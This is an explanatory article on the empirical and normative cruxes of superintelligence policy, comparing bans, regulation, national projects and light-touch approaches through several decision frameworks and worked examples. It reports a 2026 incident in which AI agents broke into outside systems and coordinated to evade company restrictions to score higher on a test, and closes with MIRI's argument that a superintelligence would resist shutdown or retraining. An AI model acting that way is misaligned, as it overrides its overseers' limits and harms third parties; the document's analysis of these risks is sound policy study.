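# Empirical and normative cruxes in superintelligence policy

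## The policy positions and what makes a question a crux

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writers treat it as the stage after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence became a subject of legislation during 2026, as the people building the most capable systems began to say publicly that it might be close. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he had "a strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors. He was concerned that nobody was prepared for it.

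Much of the worry concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If alignment fails badly enough, the result could be loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer correct them. In a milder episode, made public in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Senator Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 of the agents had found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. People did find the breach, so this was not a full loss of control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety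 slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode forced the company to pause its own model training.

People alarmed by such events still want very different things from government. Some would outlaw superintelligence, some would license it, and others would have the state build it first.

### What makes a question a crux

A question is a crux for someone if different answers they find plausible would lead them to prefer different policies. Even a very important question may not be a crux. Someone who is certain that no government could enforce a halt will oppose one however hard alignment turns out to be, so the difficulty of alignment is not a crux for them. It may be the only crux for someone who thinks a halt could be enforced.

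Empirical cruxes concern what is or will be true, such as whether other countries would stop if one's own did. In early 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Senator Sanders's office quoted both statements as support for restraint in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. They are better read as conditional, and the crux is whether the condition would be met.

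Normative cruxes concern what is valuable, fair or permissible. Suppose two people agree that a new model carries a 1% chance of killing everyone and a large chance of curing diseases. One thinks the risk is worth taking, while the other thinks no private company may impose it on people without their consent. No experiment would resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts.

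In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suggests a way to find cruxes. He asks readers who dismiss the risk of uncontrolled superintelligence what would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraining AI development. A person whose policy would stay the same has some other objection, which arguments about the risk will not address.

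### Intervention and restraint

Public debate usually puts the positions on one line running from "accelerate" to "stop". That line merges two questions. The first is how far governments should intervene, where intervention means government action that limits, directs or takes over AI development. The other is how much restraint there should be, meaning how far anyone, whether a government, a company or the parties to a treaty, should hold back the development or deployment of AI. The answers come apart:

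| | Development held back | Development not held back |
|---|---|---|
| Government intervenes | A halt under an international treaty | A national project to build superintelligence |
| Government stays out | A company's voluntary slowdown | Light-touch policy |

Each cell combines the extremes of two scales, and real proposals often fall between them. Restraint can mean a slower pace, a pause (a temporary stop with a planned end) or a halt (a stop of indefinite length, lifted only when stated conditions are met). Proposals also differ in timing, since a person can support building the means to intervene without supporting an intervention now. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a mechanism that would give developers and governments "the option" to slow or temporarily pause together, as Quartz (2026) reported. The next month 1,324 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*,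 asking the US government to support international work on the tools for such a step. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credited the letter's success partly to the drafters' decision to ask for the groundwork for a future intervention and leave open whether to intervene now.

### The positions in their holders' terms

The clearest statement of prohibition is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Congress has not passed it. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), though signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had already asked for a prohibition. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar describe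 two stops. The first would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. The second would stop other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. They call the second stop a pause, but it is a halt in the sense used here because it ends when conditions are met, not on a set date. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems, the most capable of their time, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere, so the bill belongs in the same category as a treaty halt.

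The bill covers more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which means it covers AGI. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Like most positions, theirs rests on both empirical and normative claims. They say that companies are losing control of their products, which is an empirical claim. They also say that the public, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", should determine humanity's future, which is a normative claim that would stand even if the products were safe.

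The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen take a milder version of the same position. In July 2026 they proposed a deal among all the major world powers to prevent a race to superintelligence, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Larsen spoke of stretching development over "maybe a decade or so", because they feared it would otherwise take a single year.

Under regulated development, companies continue building AI, but government can set conditions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued for this approach in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wants mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier. He also wants shared standards for when development "should slow or stop", so developers that meet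 the standards could continue. In a letter to OpenAI on the same day, 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) pressed for "mandatory independent auditing and oversight" under his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Amodei had gone further in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wanted their release "blocked or reversed" if they fell short of high safety standards, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

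People who put national advantage first want their country to stay ahead of a rival. In May 2026 President Donald Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to do anything that would get in the way of that lead, according to JBizNews in *Trump Pulls AI Oversight Order at the Last Minute*. This aim alone does not determine how much government should do, but some who hold it think the state should take charge. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, as Lawfare recounts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues on security grounds that if superintelligence confers an unmatched strategic advantage, it should not be built in private laboratories open to Chinese espionage and sabotage.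 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier written more bluntly in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that a startup "is simply not equipped" to run the country's most important defence project.

Public ownership also has supporters who care little about a race. In August 2026 the blog Schneier on Security published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, which proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. The proposal belongs in the same cell of the table as the Manhattan Project plan, though someone who backed one might well dislike the other.

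Supporters of light-touch policy can share the aim of beating China but take the opposite view of the state's role. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned in June 2026 against "an FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves drugs. He put the American lead at six to nine months, so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). According to Lawfare, supporters of this position wanted limited intervention only until evidence showed that existing law could not steer AI towards national goals.

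The administration's conduct shows that a government may not stick to the position the table gives it. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, Trump asked companies to let federal agencies see certain frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the ban on 30 June. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that favours leaving AI to ordinary market constraints, reads this as a conflict between two stories that Washington had tried to believe at once, one about an uncontrollable technology and the other about a race. The White House also asked OpenAI to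 delay the broad release of a model, and Sacks publicly complained that the country was departing from its strategy "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported.

The remaining position is restraint without government. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. Pachocki wrote a month later that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He did not think voluntary slowdowns were enough, and called for governments to make international coordination a top priority.

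### The industry split of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown in the improvement of AI capabilities. He warned that a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman quickly agreed. Four days later, the Associated Press article *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) set out the main figures' positions. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI, opposed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a middle position, welcoming "deliberate pacing" but objecting to leaving control with "a handful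 of entities".

The supporters agreed far more about restraint than about intervention. Anthropic's public policy chief asked for a national testing law "with the power to block" unsafe models. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge what to release, and preferred that competitors review each other's models for a week or two. Hassabis proposed a standards body, probably with industry funding, modelled on the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid. None of these positions amounts to the halt that Sanders and Casar want, though headlines in the same fortnight made them easy to confuse with it.

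Zuckerberg objected to an industry-wide slowdown because he thought every laboratory already had "the responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it can train models safely, since it faces significant liability for harm. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, Huang held that market forces made new laws unnecessary and has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Their crux is whether a company's private incentives cover the harms in question. They may cover ordinary accidents, but the argument is weaker for a catastrophe, because no company can pay damages beyond what it owns, and the worst catastrophes would leave no survivors to bring a lawsuit.

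These statements are imperfect evidence of what the speakers believe, since everyone quoted has money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

### How a shared fear leads to opposite policies

How much people fear superintelligence does not determine whether they want to stop it or build it, as Carlsmith's example of two countries racing shows. In it, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does, but the eventual chance falls to 10% if neither rushes. Everyone who accepts these figures is badly frightened, but they can still disagree about what to do.

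The missing pieces are what the rival will do and how much one would mind living in the rival's world. Carlsmith leaves the second open, so some values are needed for illustration. Score extinction at 0, a surviving world led by your own country at 1, one led by the rival at 0.5, and the mixed world that follows mutual restraint at 0.75. Assume that if both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected scores for your country are then:

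| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | half of 0.50 plus half of 0.20 = 0.35 |

The best choice is to do what the rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. The two choices are equally good when the chance that the rival will hold back is about 46%. Given the same estimate of the danger, someone who puts that chance at 40% will favour racing and someone who puts it at 55% will favour restraint. The rival's intentions are therefore an empirical crux for anyone who finds values on both sides of the threshold plausible.

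Suppose the facts stay the same, but a person regards a world led by the rival as no better than extinction and scores it 0. The mixed world, halfway between the two, drops to 0.5. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.45, less than the 0.50 from racing alone, so the normative crux alone leads this person to race even against a rival who is certain to hold back. This simplified example assumes that going slowly cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. People who think extra time would do little for alignment will reject that assumption. Carlsmith adds that a country whose leaders do not believe in the danger may race regardless of what others do.

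People who fear superintelligence also disagree over issues that have less to do with foreign rivals. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI, though he does not think this excuses recklessness. Carlsmith favours being able to restrain AI, but worries that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian states. Someone who shares his estimate of the risk could still oppose a treaty by giving more weight to those drawbacks.

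Researchers' career choices show the same split. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he would not contribute to a race with OpenAI towards systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution" two days earlier, stayed at OpenAI and kept its research directed at recursive self-improvement, arguing that a laboratory has no other way to remain at the frontier. Both men fear what the race may produce, but they disagree about whether someone inside a leading laboratory can make the outcome safer and, if not, whether taking part is permissible.

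Amodei changed his policy position within a year, though his fear of AI's dangers remained the same. In January 2026, he described those dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* but thought a general stop was unworkable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September, he was asking for an immediate slowdown and an attempt to get those countries to join. He still called China's cooperation difficult, but he cited the accelerating pace of AI and how much worse July's incident could have been.

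## Frameworks that turn beliefs into policy recommendations

Amodei changed his policy when he changed his mind about how fast AI was moving. Some analysts have tried to work out in advance how policy should change with beliefs. They pick a few questions, list the possible answers and name the policy that suits each combination of answers.

### A grid of alignment difficulty and timelines

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (December 2024), Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke compare three strategies. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead so that they can build defences before dangerous AI spreads. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a small alliance takes control of its laboratories and races to build aligned AI first, so it can stop anyone else from building something worse. A Global Moratorium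 slows or stops frontier development worldwide above a certain capability level, to allow time for alignment research and better institutions.

Their choice among the three depends on two variables. One is the time left until "transformative AI", meaning systems that could replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task, which is close to AGI. The other is how hard alignment is, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current training techniques are enough. At 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as probes that read a model's internal states. At 8 to 10, they need fundamentally new approaches, or nothing works at all. The original chart is continuous. Simplified to nine cells, with the reasons, it looks like this:

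| | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy alignment** | Strategic Advantage: racing makes cooperation hard, and one controlled project limits misuse. With only two or three years left, a Moratorium | Cooperative Development: rules have time to mature, and many trustworthy systems can help with defence | Cooperative Development: the same reasons apply more strongly, and a national race would start an arms race too early |
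| **Moderate** | Strategic Advantage or a Moratorium: there is little time to learn to tell real alignment from faked | Cooperative Development with much stronger institutions, or Strategic Advantage if ordinary regulation cannot instil enough rigour | Cooperative Development: the science of alignment has time to improve |
| **Very hard** | Moratorium: whoever builds the system loses control of it | Moratorium: the same reason | Cooperative Development: safer kinds of AI may appear, and a push for a moratorium would come too soon |

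Alignment difficulty is not a crux for someone who expects transformative AI in more than 20 years, because Cooperative Development ranks first at every level of difficulty. For someone who expects it within five years, the choice between racing and a moratorium depends on alignment difficulty, except at the very shortest timelines, where the moratorium ranks first even if alignment is easy.

Cooperative Development does not appear in the column for short timelines, because the incentives to race or defect would be too strong. People who expect superintelligence within a few years and still prefer testing rules to a halt therefore need a further premise, most often that a halt is impossible. The grid excludes that premise because Martin, Bullock and Katzke assumed that all three strategies are feasible in principle. They did think Cooperative Development would be the easiest to bring about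 and a moratorium the hardest.

They also asked readers to start out indifferent between the strategies, so each cell shows how the two variables should shift a reader's preference. Someone who thinks a national race would end in war can accept the whole grid and still reject Strategic Advantage, even in the cell most favorable to it. The direction of the shift also depends partly on values. The framework's ranked aims start with avoiding extinction and then avoiding the permanent lock-in of bad or needlessly narrow values. Getting the benefits of AI sooner is not among them, so a reader who cares a great deal about curing today's patients might fill in some cells differently.

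The axes also cover two further questions. Martin, Bullock and Katzke expect short timelines to go with a fast takeoff (takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it), and hard alignment to go with a world in which attack is easier than defence. Those links may not hold. For example, someone could think that AI will be easy to align but that engineered viruses will still be very hard to stop, and none of the nine cells fits that view well.

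Timelines also depend partly on policy, so a person cannot simply find the column for their timeline and read off a policy. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that his group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A delay like that would move the world roughly from the left column to the middle one, where Cooperative Development becomes an option again unless alignment is very hard.

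### Choosing without knowing the cell

Nobody knows which row the world is in. One reader of the analysis objected that even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium, because misalignment would be so much worse than waiting. If a good outcome is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, then going ahead is worth 1 − p, where p is the chance that alignment is hard enough to make going ahead fatal. Waiting is worth 1 − c, where c is the loss from waiting until someone has solved alignment. Waiting is therefore better whenever p is larger than c. For example, if waiting loses 5% of the value of a good outcome, a 6% chance of hard alignment is enough to justify it, even though alignment is far more likely to be easy.

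The reader allowed one exception, for a moratorium with a reasonable chance of permanently preventing friendly AI. If that chance is 20%, and a world that never builds superintelligence is worth half as much as one that builds it safely, the expected loss from waiting rises from 0.05 to 0.14. A 6% chance of hard alignment is then no longer enough to justify waiting.

A co-author of the analysis replied that each cell assumes certainty about both variables, and agreed that weighting the cells by probability would probably favour a moratorium more than the grid does. But the co-author added that the objection leaves out the risk of a moratorium only partly succeeding. If it slows the careful developers while a reckless one carries on, the world loses its chance to build defences, which may be worse than never having tried a moratorium.

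Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer a strategy that can be changed later. Cooperative Development can turn into either of the other two strategies, whereas an arms race is hard to call off. A moratorium can give way to cautious development, but if chips keep improving during it, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capabilities as new algorithms run on much faster hardware. Martin, Bullock and Katzke therefore treat Cooperative Development as the default if it can work, though by their own grid it can't on short timelines.

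### Four scenarios from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, begin with the ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They describe four scenarios:

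- **Off Switch and Halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. Later they use this "off switch" to halt frontier development, possibly for decades.
- **US National Project.** The American government races to build superintelligence and to gain control over AI development worldwide.
- **Light-Touch.** Companies stay in charge and governments interfere little, much as when Barnett and Scher were writing.
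- **Threat of Sabotage.** Great powers hold one another back by threatening to disrupt rival projects.

They then judge how much each scenario exposes the world to four kinds of catastrophe:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
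| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Off Switch and Halt is the only scenario without a High rating. Barnett and Scher based these ratings on reasoning about each scenario, not on measurement. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate drawback, outside the four ratings, so the scenario's three Low ratings assume that the halt works. A halt that only partly works might deserve its own row, and its ratings would be worse.

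The off switch requires much less agreement than the halt. Barnett and Scher argue that someone who doubts that AI will escape control could still want an off switch as a tool against terrorism or the spread of dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, MIRI's *Summary* still held that only a global halt is sufficient, and that governments should build the off switch first if a halt is not yet politically possible. It adds that the danger of authoritarian lock-in is fairly low if countries build the off switch together, and more severe if the halt comes after one state has won a commanding lead.

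In an appendix called "Key points of disagreement", Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that would change their predictions and plans if they were substantially wrong. The left column below condenses their list, and the right column shows what would follow for the choice between the scenarios.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Countries can agree on a long halt and have the means to enforce it | The preferred option disappears |
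| Other strategies carry major risks that are hard to reduce | Improving a national project or the present system becomes worthwhile |
| AGI and superintelligence are possible and would transform the world | There is little reason either to race or to halt |
| Dangerous AI will come within years or decades, and will go from human level to superhuman in under ten years | Governments have more time to watch and adjust |
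| Alignment is hard | Every scenario that keeps building becomes less dangerous |
| Defences will often fail against AI-enabled attacks | Light-Touch looks better on misuse |
| The US government will come to take AI seriously | Light-Touch may last longer |
| China will respond to an American project | A US National Project carries less risk of war |
| Nobody wins a race, because the winner's AI would probably be misaligned | It matters who gets there first |
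| A decisive advantage over all rivals is possible but takes advanced AI | A national project is pointless, or unnecessary |
| A drive for that advantage could easily cause conflict | The war rating of a national project falls |

They add that the four scenarios themselves must be reasonably likely. The items differ in how much each can change the recommendation on its own. If a halt is infeasible, the recommendation fails. If alignment proves easy, the US National Project is no longer rated High for loss of control, but it is still rated High for war and lock-in, so a defender of the project has at least two more arguments to win. Some items also depend on others. The claim that nobody wins a race depends almost entirely on the claim that alignment is hard.

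A halt may also be feasible only for a limited time. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release catastrophically dangerous models, and that they may not notice when they pass the point of no return. If Barnett is right, a halt that is feasible when someone forms a view may no longer be feasible by the time a government acts on it.

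### What the two frameworks take for granted

Martin, Bullock and Katzke's grid varies alignment difficulty and timelines, and assumes that a moratorium is feasible and that good-faith dealings with China are possible. Barnett and Scher's framework for MIRI varies the political response and assumes that alignment is hard. They list feasibility, which the grid takes as given, first among the things that could prove them wrong. People who disagree about whether alignment is easy can therefore use the grid to trace the consequences, but MIRI's ratings won't help them. Neither framework has an axis for whether Beijing would keep a promise, though both mention the question.

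The frameworks also offer different policy options. Off Switch and Halt is close to a Global Moratorium, and the US National Project is close to Strategic Advantage. Cooperative Development has no counterpart in MIRI's set, because Light-Touch leaves companies mostly free. Mandatory testing with the power to block a release, which Anthropic asked for in September 2026, falls between Light-Touch and Off Switch and Halt. Barnett and Scher conclude that every alternative to a halt is unacceptably dangerous, but they did not rate this kind of testing. They do say that events will probably mix the scenarios.

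The disagreement over national projects is substantive. Martin, Bullock and Katzke think a central project could put as much effort into alignment as it wanted, so it would handle a moderately difficult alignment problem better than regulators could. Barnett and Scher think the race would leave the project no time for caution. Which view is right depends largely on how long a lead the project has and whether its leaders would use that lead to improve safety.

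### Newer frameworks

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman take a different approach in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight worlds, with a different policy for the United States in each:

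| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls to the limit, perhaps try a fragile deal on mutual restraint | Guard the lead, and slow down alone if safety requires it |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | Race defensively and prepare the country for widespread dangerous AI | Holding back makes more sense; otherwise use a brief lead to build defences |
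| **Limited AI, hard to copy** | Invest steadily and spread American systems abroad | Settle into a comfortable lead and concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| **Limited AI, easy to copy** | Compete to spread systems fastest, perhaps by giving safe versions away | Compete on deployment, with investment following expected revenue |

Sullivan and Feldman advise policymakers to choose the most likely of the eight worlds, test each policy there, and then check how much harm it would do in the worst worlds if that guess is wrong. If a policy does well in all eight, none of the three questions is a crux for it.

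The framework has no axis for alignment difficulty. Loss of control appears as a danger to manage in the superintelligence worlds, and the two authors suggest that a choice between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence could be added as an axis once superintelligence is clearly within reach. For anyone who shares Pachocki's expectations, that moment has more or less arrived. Without the extra axis, the top-left cell can support both a crash programme and a mutual slowdown, because the framework leaves out the fact that would decide between them.

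Evidence already bears on the third question. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which would put the United States in the right-hand column and give it room to slow down alone. However, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, note that critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But this is a company's plan rather than a national strategy. American policy may also change the answer. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears, while Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence first.

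Roussel and colleagues model when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the two states, the advantage from winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and, above all, the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning safely. If that relative harm is high enough, both states pause. If it is low, both race, and the incentive to race is strongest when they are nearly level. If it is intermediate, either each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses and the other tries to overtake.

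Carlsmith's two racing countries can fall under either trust or a mutual race, depending on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing, and they cite open letters, government actions and opinion polls that show rising concern. In their model, however, the outcome depends on the states' own estimates, and public polls are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe.

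*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by political will rather than alignment difficulty. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which allows ten years for safety work and a slow takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team works inside a company with little support and limited computing power. A belief about political will can change which plan a researcher works on without changing which one they would like governments to choose. Some apparent disagreements about policy arise because one person is describing the best outcome and another the best use of their time.

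Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a few axes can capture the dispute. In *The Crux List*, he lists a great many questions that could change someone's estimate of the danger, and concludes that "There is no compact central disagreement". He may well be right about beliefs, but a policy choice depends on fewer things. Most of his questions can affect it only by changing estimates of how much danger the policy would remove, whether it would work, or what downsides it would have.

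### A worked example

A simple inequality puts those quantities together. Score a good outcome at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. A pause is then better than carrying on when

h × D > cost of delayed benefits + cost of concentrated power or a rival's lead + cost of never restarting

where h is the chance that the pause holds and D is the fall in the probability of catastrophe if it does. The numbers below are invented. They start with h at 0.5, D at 0.10, and costs of 0.01 for delay, 0.02 for power and 0.01 for never restarting.

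| | h × D | Total cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.050 | 0.040 | Pause |
| h falls to 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.040 | Carry on |
| Power cost doubles to 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.060 | Carry on |
| Delay cost halves to 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.035 | Pause |

For someone who finds all these values plausible, the chance that the pause holds and the cost in power are cruxes. Halving the delay cost would only strengthen an already sufficient case for the pause, so the delay cost is not a crux. It becomes a third crux for anyone who thinks it might exceed 0.02, since the total cost would then pass 0.05. The thresholds for the other terms are 0.4 for h, 0.08 for D and 0.03 for the power cost.

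The formula treats its terms as independent, but a single design choice can change several of them. Inspectors with sweeping powers would make a pause more likely to hold, but would also concentrate power. If they raised h to 0.7 but tripled the expected loss from concentrated power to 0.06, the pause's total expected loss would be 0.08, more than its expected benefit of 0.07. A longer pause might remove more danger, but it would delay more benefits and give governments more time to cheat. The formula also leaves out the harm from a pause that fails. If a failed pause raised the probability of catastrophe by 0.03, the expected loss would be half of that, or 0.015, which is enough to reverse the formula's original result.

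D also depends on who pauses and for how long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed. In that model, a 36-month pause that both sides keep leaves a 2.3% chance of global catastrophe. A leader that pauses alone has 12 months before the follower overtakes, and the chance is 29% even if the leader picks the best moment to start. With a 36-month takeoff, the figures are 10.3% and 49%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the gap is wide enough that two people arguing about "a pause" may have very different values of D in mind.

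*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows how D could be zero or negative. Its model adds up danger over time as a hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Each month of pause lowers H by m × A − w, where m is the fraction of the remaining hazard that a month of safety research removes, A is the remaining hazard and w is the exposure added by a month of waiting. In the example, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month lowers H by about 0.117. Because returns diminish, a 12-month pause counts as only 7.48 effective months. It lowers H by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. But if research during the pause achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure.

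The inequality also omits timing. It compares pausing now with not pausing, but a government could instead prepare now and pause later, when AI might be more dangerous and a pause harder to enforce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has directly modelled the choice of when to launch superintelligence.

Finally, the costs combine probabilities with values. A power cost of 0.02 might stand for a 4% chance of a world half as good as the best one. Someone who accepts the 4% but thinks life under unchecked power has no value would write 0.04 and continue building. People who object on grounds of consent would reject the calculation itself.

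## How hard alignment is and whether time makes it easier

In the inequality above, a pause is worth having only if D, the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe, is large enough. People usually defend a high or low D by saying how hard they think alignment is, but "hard" can mean several things. They may mean that a superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape control, that developers will not notice failures or be able to correct them before one is fatal, or that researchers would need a very long time to solve the problem.

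Separating these gives D = p × (1 − q) × t, where p is the chance that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control, q is the chance that developers find and fix the failure in weaker systems first, and t is the share of the remaining risk that the extra time removes. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the risk without a pause is 0.3, and a pause that removes a third of it has a D of 0.1. Raising p to 0.9 would raise D by half. But someone who raises p because they think alignment needs decades of new science should also lower t, perhaps by much more.

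Carlsmith similarly distinguishes safety progress (the ability to develop new capabilities safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast danger) and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it). Restraint alone only postpones the danger. To lower it, people have to use the time for safety progress or better risk evaluation.

Published probabilities of disaster tend to combine all of this with timing. The estimates of one person, Paul Christiano, show how. He heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a 10%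 risk overall means a risk of roughly 30% in the cases where superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his estimate as a 50% chance of disaster if development goes ahead as fast as possible.

### The case for extreme difficulty

MIRI makes the fullest case that p is close to 1 and q is close to 0. *The Problem*, which it published in 2025, begins by claiming that AI will not stay near human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. If the same happens in science and strategy, developers will have little time to study systems that are as able as people but too weak to be fatal.

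MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue goals persistently. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, though it has no feelings about winning. Companies want AI that can do long real-world tasks, which need the same persistence. A person trying to switch off or retrain such a system is another obstacle, because either step would make its current goal less likely to be achieved.

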